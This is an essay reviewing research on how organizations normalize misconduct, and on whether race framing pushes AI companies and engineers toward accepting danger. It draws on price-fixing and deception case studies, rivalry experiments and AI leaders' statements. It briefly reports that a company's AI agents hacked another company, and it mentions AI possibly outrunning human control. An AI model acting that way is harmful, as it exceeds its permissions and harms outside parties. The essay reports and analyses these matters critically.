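In compromise, a person ends up adopting the practice while trying to solve a real dilemma. For example, an alarm goes off when a worker has half loaded a truck with refrigerated medicine, which will spoil if everyone leaves. She stays because it looks like the lesser evil. *Normalization of toxicity in organizations* (Mergen, Özbilgin and Tekeste, 2026) describes compromise differently, as complicity that ties people to the group. The first kind of compromise can lead to the second, since a worker who stayed for the medicine will find it awkward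 to report colleagues who stay for weaker reasons. Of the three routes, compromise is the closest to the race argument, which holds that building a dangerous technology is bad, but less bad than letting someone worse build it first.

This list leaves out open threats because Ashforth and Anand think they work badly. If the supervisor says, "Keep loading or you're fired," the worker knows why she keeps loading. She doesn't need to persuade herself that it is safe, so her opinion doesn't change. She may comply only while he is watching, quit, or call the authorities. But if she believes she chose to stay, she has to reconcile that choice with her view of herself, and the easiest way is to decide that the alarm doesn't matter.

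That reasoning comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who act against their beliefs feel discomfort and often relieve it by changing the beliefs. Recent evidence that choice matters to this effect is poor. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, some arguing against the writer's own view. Those who felt free to refuse did not change their attitudes significantly more than those who felt they had little choice. But people who wrote against their own view did change their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, so taking part may change people's minds even when they feel they have to. The other objections to threats, that they cause resentment and whistleblowing, don't depend on dissonance.

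The model also allows for milder pressure. According to the University of Arkansas, a group first uses remarks to get a reluctant newcomer to conform. If that fails, members insult and ostracize the newcomer until the person leaves. After enough people leave, the remaining members all seem to agree.

### How the three processes support each other

A routine makes rationalizing easier because few people look for something wrong in an ordinary task. Ready-made reasons make training easier because a veteran can answer a newcomer's question before it becomes an objection. Newcomers who have accepted the reasons then keep the routine going and train the next group. Ashforth and Anand call these three processes an "unholy trinity" that actively resists change, and they argue that corruption becomes lasting and collective only if all three are present.

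Taniguchi and Asai note that institutionalization means almost the same thing as normalization, so the claim that one causes the other is partly true by definition and explains little. It is more informative to say that a practice will not last unless people share reasons for it and newcomers learn them. The pharmacy case doesn't fit this well, because the clerk needed no reason at all. Division of labor sustained the practice in place of rationalization, much as structural secrecy did at NASA.

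Mergen and colleagues add that the model includes outside conditions such as competition only as background, and doesn't specify which pressures they create or how those pressures start the three processes. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the model to a race between AI companies.

### The electrical-equipment conspiracy

In February 1961, 29 electrical equipment makers and 44 of their executives faced sentencing in Philadelphia for fixing prices, according to Time's *Corporations*. General Electric and Westinghouse were the largest companies. The charges covered 1956 to 1959 and equipment worth about $1.7 billion a year, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*. The criminologist Gilbert Geis studied the defendants through court records and Senate testimony. In *White Collar Crime*, he reports that some held office in their churches, one headed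 a chamber of commerce, and another had organized a Little League.

Executives testified that price-fixing was already established when they started their jobs, and Geis concluded that they took it up as they did the rest of the work. George Burens, a vice president of General Electric, told the Senate that a superior had described meeting competitors to set prices as the only way to run that part of the business. Burens had been convicted and had a reason to blame his boss, but his account matches what others said about their own superiors.

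The price fixing had its own routines. Participants called the attendance list the "Christmas card list" and a meeting "choir practice." In August 1956, executives from General Electric and other manufacturers stayed in separate cabins at a camp in Ontario while a messenger carried proposals between them. Prices for heavy control equipment then rose 10%.

General Electric had a written policy against colluding with competitors, and managers signed it. *Business Adventures* (Brooks, 1969), which is based on Senate hearings, describes managers who believed that a superior could order them to follow the policy, wink, and mean the opposite. One executive testified that he had replaced a man who took the policy too seriously to talk to competitors. The replacement therefore learned what the company wanted before his first meeting.

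The justifications fit easily into the table. A Westinghouse executive said he had known the meetings were illegal but had not thought them criminal, because he assumed a crime had to hurt somebody. Another witness used the replacement excuse, saying that if he had refused, the company would have removed him and found someone who would go. Geis also noticed that some of the men filed false travel claims to hide from their employer where they had been, even though they were committing the crime on its behalf. They never overcharged it by claiming for a longer trip than the one they had taken.

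The case so far fits the model, but it also fits the amoral-calculator account. The judge fined the companies a total of $1,787,000, as Time reported, which is about a tenth of one percent of one year's sales of the equipment. A 1% price increase would have brought in $17 million a year. Customers later sued for triple damages, which made the conspiracy far more expensive, but an executive in 1956 had little reason to expect a severe penalty.

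The way the conspiracy ended fits the calculator account. In October 1959, a court jailed four Ohio businessmen in another antitrust case, the first defendants in such a case to be jailed after pleading no contest. According to Time, some electrical executives then agreed to testify in return for immunity. The change in the likely penalty had quickly changed what they did.

The code names also show that the executives still knew the practice was illegal. Their superiors, their predecessors and a low expected fine had helped them stop minding that. In the strongest form of institutionalization, people act without thinking about whether a practice is proper, but these executives hid in separate cabins. The case supports the model's account of how practices pass from one manager to the next much better than it supports the idea that people stop noticing that a practice is improper.

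In *Commonwealth Edison Co. v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1965), a lawsuit brought by customers, I-T-E later argued that the larger manufacturers had economically coerced it into joining them. The judge found that I-T-E had not offered enough facts to support this defense. Competitive pressure may still have been real, but I-T-E faced triple damages and had an obvious reason to describe the pressure as irresistible.

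### A company whose product was a lie

*Trusted to Deceive* (Jenkins and Delbridge, 2017), the best field study of the model, examines a lawful British company under the pseudonym VoiceTel. Its receptionists answered calls for other businesses while pretending to be in those businesses' offices. Over nine months, the researchers interviewed 66 people, including 48 receptionists, 30 of whom discussed lying as part of the job.

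Many receptionists said they felt uncomfortable at first. One said she had stuttered when she started because she knew she was lying, but the lies now came easily. Receptionists told callers that a client had just stepped away from his desk, or invented a sales team for a man who worked alone. If a caller asked for directions, a receptionist might say she was new to the area. When the same caller pressed one receptionist repeatedly, she claimed to be blind, and her colleagues were still telling the story.

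Each part of the model appears in some form. The owners built the company on concealment from the beginning. Receptionists justified the lies as loyalty to clients and good service, and said the lies did callers no harm. Newcomers trained beside experienced colleagues for about six weeks, and team leaders passed on good lines to use. The rewards were mostly social. People enjoyed the acting, and being an "expert liar" brought status.

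The owners left receptionists to work out with each client how far to go with the lies, and some went further than the company asked. This fits the argument that people embrace a practice more fully when they feel they chose it. Leaving the decision to receptionists also distanced the owners from any particular lie.

Another possible explanation is that VoiceTel selected people who were already comfortable lying, rather than socializing them into it. The company had not advertised a job in two years. It paid staff £250 for recommending a successful recruit, and applicants sat beside receptionists who then advised on whether they would fit in. Selection alone would not explain why people remembered finding the lies hard at first, so the company probably did change them. But the researchers interviewed only people who still worked there. Anyone who never got used to lying could have quit, and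 those who stayed would still have described growing more comfortable with it.

Jenkins and Delbridge had gone to VoiceTel to study call-centre work and discovered the deception during the interviews. They applied the model afterwards, so a good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. They also didn't ask callers how they felt about the deception. VoiceTel had practiced concealment from its founding, so the study offers little evidence about how an honest company becomes dishonest. Its evidence about newcomers is fairly strong, because the company had grown from four people in 2000 to 97 in 2007, and almost everyone had joined after the founders made the original decision.

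### Do people get there in small steps?

Suh, Sweeney and colleagues (2018), in *Boiling the Frog Slowly*, interviewed 13 former senior finance executives whom prosecutors had charged in major accounting frauds. The executives mostly described a gradual slide, strongly influenced by the people around them and by pressure to meet financial expectations. They were unusually well placed to know how the frauds developed, but they were explaining themselves years later, after their careers were ruined, and a gradual slide reflects better on them than a deliberate decision. The study had no comparison group of executives who took the same first steps and stopped.

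Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked participants to approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. The estimates rose gradually for some participants and suddenly for others. Participants were more likely to approve inflated estimates that had risen gradually. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had falsified data in four later papers, which she denies. The penny-jar paper was not one of the four, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

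*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested how gradually rising rewards affect people's own cheating. Participants solved problems for money over three rounds and could misreport their scores. In one group, the pay per problem rose from 25 cents to $1 to $2.50. The other group could earn nothing until the last round, when it also received $2.50 per problem. People in the first group were more than twice as likely to cheat in that round. The researchers found that moral disengagement, which is closely related to rationalization, explained part of the difference.

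In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues found the opposite in four experiments with a bribery game. Participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had committed minor corruption first. One possible explanation is that people who expect to do something wrong only once can treat it as an exception, while people who take a series of small bribes have to keep justifying them.

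Small steps can evidently make misconduct easier, but they are not the only way it starts and may not be the usual way. The experiments involve small sums and last less than a day. In a company, different people often take the later steps, without having seen how the practice began. No participant in these studies joined halfway through and took the current level of misconduct as normal, as most new employees would.

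### Does the model apply to lawful risks?

Ashforth and Anand define corruption as the "misuse of authority for personal, sub-unit or organizational gain." Companies usually act for gain, so the harder question is what counts as "misuse." *How Corruption is Tolerated in the Greek Public Sector* (2020) includes illegal, unethical or illegitimate conduct, while Pinto and colleagues require the conduct to be illegal. Under the broader definition, a lawful release that exposed the public to a serious danger without its consent might count as misuse, but AI companies and their critics disagree about whether such a release is unethical.

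In the electrical case, everyone could agree that the meetings were illegal, so a researcher could call the executives' reasons rationalizations without prejudging much. But if an AI engineer points to a careless rival to justify her work, a researcher who calls that a rationalization is assuming that she is wrong.

Institutionalization is the easiest part of the model to apply to lawful risk. A company can keep a routine after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, whether the routine is harmless, useful or dangerous. Any safety threshold that a company sets once and never revisits is clearly similar to the pharmacy's error rate. Socialization also applies, as VoiceTel, a lawful business with happy employees, shows. Rationalization applies only in part. Employees may well exchange ready-made reasons for accepting a lawful risk, but an outsider can't use the model to judge whether those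 reasons are bad.

The original model fits AI companies least well on secrecy. In that model, the cocoon protects the group's reasons from outsiders who would find them absurd, but AI executives make the race argument in public, and many outsiders agree with it. The Greek study helps here because it describes normalization without secrecy, based on interviews with 58 managers about corruption that was already common knowledge. Many of the managers thought the corruption should end, yet they accepted it as part of daily life. The study calls it second-order normalization when bystanders come to tolerate a practice without approving of it. The interviews show that a practice can survive publicity and the disapproval of the people around it, but they can't show how common such tolerance is, because the study recruited only people who had seen corruption at work.

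Vaughan's account doesn't depend on misuse or guilt, because NASA's managers thought they were being careful. In principle, the two accounts predict different evidence, though a single company can produce both kinds. Code names, falsified records and reasons that people offer only to insiders support Ashforth and Anand's account, while open reviews, signed waivers and analyses that people would have gladly shown to a stranger support Vaughan's.

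An engineer needs a justification, such as pressure from rivals, only when she privately believes a release may be dangerous, and her justification may be a good one.

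## Does rivalry make people accept more harm and risk?

The race story can lead engineers to accept dangers they would otherwise refuse only if thinking about a rival changes what people are willing to do. Psychologists and economists have tested versions of this claim, mostly on strangers playing for small sums of money.

### Organizations that think they are at war

Campbell and Göritz (2014), in *Culture Corrupts!*, interviewed 14 people about the culture of corrupt organizations and reported that such organizations see themselves as fighting a war. This resembles the idea that AI companies are in a race, because in both cases hesitating can seem to help the other side.

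However, the 14 interviewees were outside experts from different occupations, so the finding is about what outsiders think insiders believe. The interviews also covered only corrupt organizations. Managers in honest companies talk about battles and enemies too, and without a comparison it is unclear whether such talk is more common in corrupt ones. Even if it is, people may have started talking that way to excuse what they were already doing.

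Campbell told Corporate Compliance Insights that the experts had described planned corruption that leaders directed and rewarded, and that benefited the organization rather than individual employees. That is closer to the amoral-calculator account than to the gradual drift Vaughan found at NASA.

### Competing against strangers

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior. Each design compared a version with competition to one without. The organizers ran 45 of the designs and randomly assigned 18,123 people among them, about 400 per design.

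The designs varied a lot. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores for 10p per correct answer. The competitive version added a 70p bonus for reporting a higher score than another participant, so lying helped people win. In another, participants turned words into numbers, and those in the competitive version received symbolic medals according to their rank. Everyone could then pay a little to raise or lower the other participants' earnings.

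On average, competition made behavior slightly worse. The effect was about 0.09 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. If you picked one person at random from the group that competed and one from the group that didn't, the one who competed would have behaved worse about 52% of the time.

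The results also depended heavily on the design. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied across designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about 30% of reasonable designs. By the researchers' strict standard, four designs gave significant evidence of harm and one gave significant evidence of improvement. In the half of the designs that other teams had rated higher, the researchers found no clear effect.

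This is the best evidence on competition in general, because the organizers published every result and fixed their main analysis in advance. It applies less directly here because participants competed briefly against strangers, and the designs mostly measured cheating, generosity and donations to charity rather than decisions about exposing the public to danger.

In a well-known 2013 experiment that seemed to show a larger effect, Falk and Szech found that people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when trading in a market than when deciding alone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced that result, but the conditions they added showed that repetition was responsible. People in the original market had faced the choice several times, while those deciding alone had faced it once. This undermines the claim that markets erode morals, but it fits rather well with the idea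 that people get used to a doubtful choice by making it repeatedly, whether or not they have a competitor.

### Competing against a rival

*Whatever it takes* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes rivalry from ordinary competition. It defines a rival as a competitor against whom winning feels more important because of a shared history, whatever the prize. The paper introduces the distinction with a 1993 libel case in which British Airways executives admitted to a campaign against Virgin Atlantic that included stealing its confidential data and telling its customers that their flights had been cancelled. The leading AI companies are few and know each other well, so rivalry may describe their relationship better than ordinary competition does.

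The researchers first looked at 2,788 matches in Italy's top soccer league from 2002 to 2009, treating teams from the same city as rivals. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between rivals and 4.25 in other matches (d = 0.91). Red cards, which are for more serious offenses, averaged 0.50 in matches between rivals and 0.33 in others (d = 0.27). The differences remained after the researchers accounted for attendance, how close the match was, the teams' positions in the league and how strict the referee usually was. Still, referees may watch players more closely in a match they expect to turn nasty.

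The next study used 70 students at Ohio State University, whose great rival is the University of Michigan. The students believed they were advising a student at another university on which of two options to choose. One option would pay the adviser 80 cents and the other student 40, and the second would do the reverse. Only the adviser knew the payoffs, so lying could earn the adviser an extra 40 cents. After the researchers excluded five students who were suspicious of the study, 12 of the 24 paired with someone from Michigan lied, compared with 5 of the 41 paired with someone from Berkeley or Virginia (d = 1.09).

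In the third study, 101 adults recruited online played the owner of a car dealership selling used equipment to Jamie, the fictional owner of a competing dealership. They had a $25,000 offer from someone else, and they earned a bigger bonus if Jamie paid more. Half read that they and Jamie had been evenly matched competitors for 20 years and felt a good deal of rivalry. The other half read that Jamie's business was fairly new and that the two had not yet competed directly. Everyone then wrote an opening message to Jamie.

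After the researchers excluded 13 suspicious participants, 56.4% of those with a rival had deceived Jamie about the other offer, compared with 32.7% of those without one (d = 0.49). The samples were small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 44 percentage points. Rivalry made little difference to outright lies about the size of the offer (28.2% with a rival, 24.5% without). Most of the gap came from vaguer deceptions, such as calling the offer "very good" or hinting at several buyers, which 11 people with a rival used, compared with four without one. People who want to think of themselves as honest may find such deceptions easier to excuse, but with only 15 people this is a guess.

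In their last study, Kilduff and colleagues asked people to think about rivals from their own lives. They concluded that rivalry puts more of a person's self-esteem and status at stake, so the person concentrates on winning and cares less about how. This would be a different problem from the race story, because a researcher can badly want to beat a former colleague without believing that the colleague is dangerous.

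Lying to a rival is also different from accepting a risk. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) tested risk taking directly with an archival study and a laboratory experiment. Rivalry increased risk taking, even though people who feel threatened often fall back on cautious, familiar strategies. The researchers attributed the increase partly to people focusing on what they could gain.

Companies may not react to rivals as individuals do. Kilduff and colleagues note that firms that meet repeatedly in several markets sometimes compete less aggressively because each fears retaliation. They also cite a 1999 survey in which salespeople who saw their markets as more competitive were less inclined to behave unethically. Both findings are compatible with the experiments, but they give reason to doubt that an effect on a participant carries over to an organization with lawyers, customers and a reputation.

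### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The replacement excuse can be a sound argument. Suppose that working through the alarm at the warehouse exposes 10 people to ammonia. If the supervisor stops work, there is a chance r that the customers move to the depot across the road, where the same work would expose 15 people. By carrying on, the supervisor changes the expected number of people exposed by

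10 − 15r.

The result is −3.5 if r is 90%, so carrying on protects people overall, but +2.5 if r is 50%, so carrying on makes things worse. The argument works only if r is above two thirds. The excuse "someone else will" therefore depends on a probability, which people who use it tend to treat as 1. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the depot drops its own precautions because the warehouse has. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to gas the crew will reject the argument whatever r is.

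People also give this argument some weight when they judge others. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) studied how the ease of replacing a person affects how responsible others hold them. Colleagues may therefore sympathize with an employee who offers this excuse, and in Ashforth and Anand's model, such sympathy is what makes a justification effective.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments to test whether people justify selfish choices with the excuse that someone else would make them anyway. They compared situations in which someone else could take the profit with situations in which nobody could, and examined whether a social norm clearly condemning the selfish choice made a difference. An earlier version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported a "clear pattern" in which participants did not use the excuse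 when such a norm existed, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no norm existed and someone else could step in. The published version more cautiously describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

If the pattern holds, AI companies are a hard case, because there is no settled norm about how much danger a developer may accept. Employees who would reject "everyone does it" as a reason to falsify a test result might accept it as a reason to release a model early. That would be a reason to write down in advance which risks are unacceptable. But the electrical-equipment executives had a law and a company policy against price fixing, and at least one of them used the excuse anyway. He gave it after he was caught, so it may have had little to do with why he went to the meetings.

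### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, comes closest to the AI case. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a company one step forward and an Unsafe move one and a half. Players also earned points in each round, worth 2p each:

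| Your move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. The prize was worth far more than the rounds.

Only the winner risked losing all their points, and only if they had made Unsafe moves. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Someone who won the 90% version after making Unsafe moves a third of the time had a 30% chance of losing all their points.

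The table below gives the expected points from a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe.

| Your Unsafe moves | 10% version | 60% version | 90% version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe move is very advantageous even in the most dangerous version, because it turns a tie into a win. But always playing Unsafe against such a cautious rival is a terrible strategy in that version.

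The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely in the 90% version than in the 60% version, but from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% version and 55.8% in the 60% version (|d| = 0.03). At that rate, a winner in the 90% version had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such relationship.

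The researchers added the 10% version later, and participants in that version chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time (d = 0.34 compared with the 60% version). This suggests that people did respond to risk when it was very low. But the three versions ran on different dates, and 69% of participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in choices may partly reflect who took part.

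The clearest pattern was that players chose Unsafe more often after their rival had just done so. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then more than twice as high, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 70%. The type of model the researchers had registered in advance gave weaker evidence (p = 0.057). The pattern also doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, because each move depends on everything both players have done before.

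When two players copy each other, one Unsafe move can lead to many more. If both start Safe and then repeat the other's last move, neither ever plays Unsafe. If only one starts Unsafe, they take turns playing Unsafe for the rest of the game. The researchers simulated strategies like these and roughly reproduced how often participants chose Unsafe in each version.

The result in the title is much weaker. Four of the models in the main analysis included players' positions in the race. In one of them, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048), but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Another gave a similar estimate that was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). By contrast, in the two simplest models, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked at position only after their main predictions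 had failed, so the finding is tentative and should be tested again.

Even if falling behind does lead to Unsafe play, the game's rules could explain it. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is far behind has little to lose by playing Unsafe. A real AI company can cause an accident even when it is behind. Players also bear all the risk they create, whereas much of the concern about AI is that companies impose risks on other people. Participants might have been more or less careful with someone else's money.

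### Competing and being told about it

The race hypothesis depends on the effect of a story about being in a race, which the race game can't isolate. Every participant had a real rival and a real prize, and read that the game was a race for supremacy. No group played alone, and no group played the same game under a more neutral description, so the results can't show how much competition or the word "race" added to unsafe play.

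In ten of the designs that Huber and colleagues ran, winning brought no money, which helps separate competition from its rewards. The results of these designs did not clearly differ from the rest, though ten is too few to detect a modest difference. Participants who received medals were still competing, because their ranking was real.

The car dealership study comes closest to isolating the effect of the story people are told. Jamie was fictional and the bonus was the same for everyone, so only the description of the relationship differed. Deception rose from about a third of participants to more than half when Jamie was described as a rival. This is fairly good evidence that a few sentences about a rival can change what people will do for the same reward.

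The study is weaker evidence about race framing, because Jamie owned a competing business in both stories, as an old rival in one and a new competitor in the other. No group read a story without a competitor. The rival story also told participants that they felt rivalry, so some may have been acting out the role they were given. Participants deceived the rival, while an AI company's decision could harm people outside the race. Nothing in the story suggested that the town would be worse off if Jamie won, whereas in the race argument the harm from a rival winning makes taking a risk look responsible.

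A closer test would give AI engineers the same evidence about a model's dangers and tell a random half of them that a careless rival was about to release something similar. The engineers would then estimate how dangerous the model was and decide whether to release it. If those who heard about the rival approved the release more often but gave the same estimate of the danger, they would be knowingly accepting more risk because of the rival, which might be sensible. If they also rated the model as safer, the news would have distorted their estimate, because a rival's plans are not evidence about the safety of their own model.

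## Do people inside AI companies share a race story?

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether AI engineers believe that a worse actor will win if their own company slows down: what leaders tell the public, what they tell their staff, and what the staff believe. Experiments on people outside AI companies can't show what the engineers believe. Leaders' public statements are easy to find, but evidence of staff beliefs is scarce.

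By the summer of 2026, AI company leaders were taking different public positions on the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an August essay in which Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." A month later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Both men had audiences to consider. A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to mention foreign rivals, and OpenAI had a reason to sound careful because it had disclosed in July that its AI agents had hacked another company.

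### What leaders tell their staff

In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to employees working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google could win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, reports that Brin recommended working 60 hours a week and coming to the office at least every weekday. Google's official policy still required three days a week in the office.

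Brin also complained that a number of people worked less than 60 hours a week and that a few did the bare minimum. So some of the people building Gemini evidently did not act as if they were in a final race.

IBTimes UK's *Google's AI Army 'Urged' to Work 60-Hour Weeks* also quotes Brin's complaint that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds." He criticized "nanny products" and wanted the company to trust its users more. This comes close to using the race to justify loosening a safeguard, but the connection is weak because the race prompted the memo as a whole, while the reason he gave for this complaint was trust in users. Many product filters also exist to prevent offensive or embarrassing answers, and removing those is different from releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon.

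In July 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would enrich "dictators." He defended the decision with a race argument. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, citing a message that WIRED obtained, reports that he said investors in the Middle East had $100 billion or more, and that without that capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier," meaning among the companies with the most advanced AI. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that he also blamed a race to the bottom among companies seeking Gulf money.

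Amodei had argued earlier that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian governments can't overpower them. That argument seems to count against taking those governments' money, while the need to keep Anthropic at the frontier counts in favor of it. Two race stories can therefore support opposite decisions, and in this case the decision followed the one about the company's own position.

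Amodei openly acknowledged what he called "a real downside." In Ashforth and Anand's model, a rationalization helps people stop noticing that anything is wrong, but Amodei was telling his staff that something was wrong.

Reports of staff messages from 2026 add a little evidence. The Information reported in April that Brin had urged Google DeepMind to close a gap in AI agents "to win the final sprint" and to make Google's models its "primary developer." If the quotation is accurate, he was using the race to justify giving more of the programming to AI. In March, Amodei apologized for a leaked memo that called OpenAI's employees "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The insult is better evidence of rivalry in Kilduff's sense than of a belief that OpenAI is dangerous.

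That memo arose from a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut back its use of them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, and its critics say its terms leave the military a lot of freedom. Either way, the prediction that "someone else will do it" was fairly accurate that week.

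In the reported passages, neither Brin nor Amodei used the race to defend a release date. But the sample is poor, because people leak messages that are surprising or embarrassing, and the messages a company publishes itself are close to press releases. For example, Google published a reorganization announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), in which Sundar Pichai told Google DeepMind's staff that Google's products bring AI to more people than any other company's.

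### Who is supposed to lose

Some leaders want to beat another company, and others want to beat China. Still others name no particular opponent but say that careful developers must stay in front.

| Company | What its leaders have said | What they used it to support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | To staff: the final race to AGI has begun, and Google can win it | Longer hours, daily attendance, faster work |
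| Anthropic | To staff: the company has to stay on the frontier. To investors: whoever trains the best models of 2025–26 will be too far ahead to catch. To the public: democracies need better models than China | Gulf investment, fundraising, limits on chip exports |
| Meta | To the public: America should speed up and slow its geopolitical rivals | Government policy that favors American AI |
| OpenAI | To the public: a late race could leave too little time for safety precautions | A promise to stop competing with a careful project that gets close first |

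The Anthropic statements to investors and the public come from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI row describes the company's charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The rows compare messages to different audiences, so some of the differences may only reflect whom the leaders were addressing.

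OpenAI's promise, which looks like the opposite of race framing, applies only if the project in the lead is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious," and anyone who believes the race story thinks the rival is neither. The third version has a similar weakness, because every company can believe it is the most careful and at most one can be right.

The statement to investors depends on an argument that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine: once AI systems can do AI research, they help build better AI systems, and a small lead grows into one that nobody can close. The size of a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose that two companies follow the same path and one is three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19, or 19%. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader is ahead by a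 factor of 2³ = 8. Someone who expects the second case has a much stronger reason to care about winning, and also a stronger reason to fear the technology, because safety researchers would have the same three months to keep up with an eightfold change.

### Is there a race with China?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the people promoting the story of a US–China race are mainly American. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he examines the strong version of the story, in which the leader gains an advantage it can keep indefinitely. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he grants that AI might plausibly allow this at some point. But he disputes the claim that the two countries are already racing for it.

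Americans promoting the story are easy to find. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues collected these examples. Citing Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent work, they conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

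American quotations can't show what people in China are doing, and there is some evidence that China is racing. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had made AGI its primary objective, though one company's goal does not establish a national race. A rival can also be close behind without trying to win, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese models that anyone can download have been catching up with American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against the claim that China is racing for permanent dominance than against the claim that America would lose its lead if it delayed for long.

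The usual reply is that AI companies compete with each other whatever China does. Felstead points to valuations in the billions, growing pay packages and a fight for market share. A Gemini engineer who gave up every belief about China would still face competition from OpenAI. Felstead adds that companies fear antitrust law if they cooperate on safety, since an agreement to pause development may count as competitors restricting output. A prosecutor could see such an agreement as somewhat similar to the electrical-equipment makers agreeing on prices. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits.

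This reply is correct, but it shows only that the companies are under production pressure. The race story also depends on the rival behaving worse, which the reply doesn't establish. The companies may also have helped to create the pressure. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had stalled laws that could have restrained all of them. On his account, the race is real, and the people who cite it are partly to blame for it.

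### An open letter from the staff

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

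A copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 (47%) came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had the most signers, although Google employs far more people.

The employees who signed the open letter wanted the means to slow AI development later, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether the time to slow down had come. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated the request by reporting for CNN that the signers wanted the government to slow AI development.

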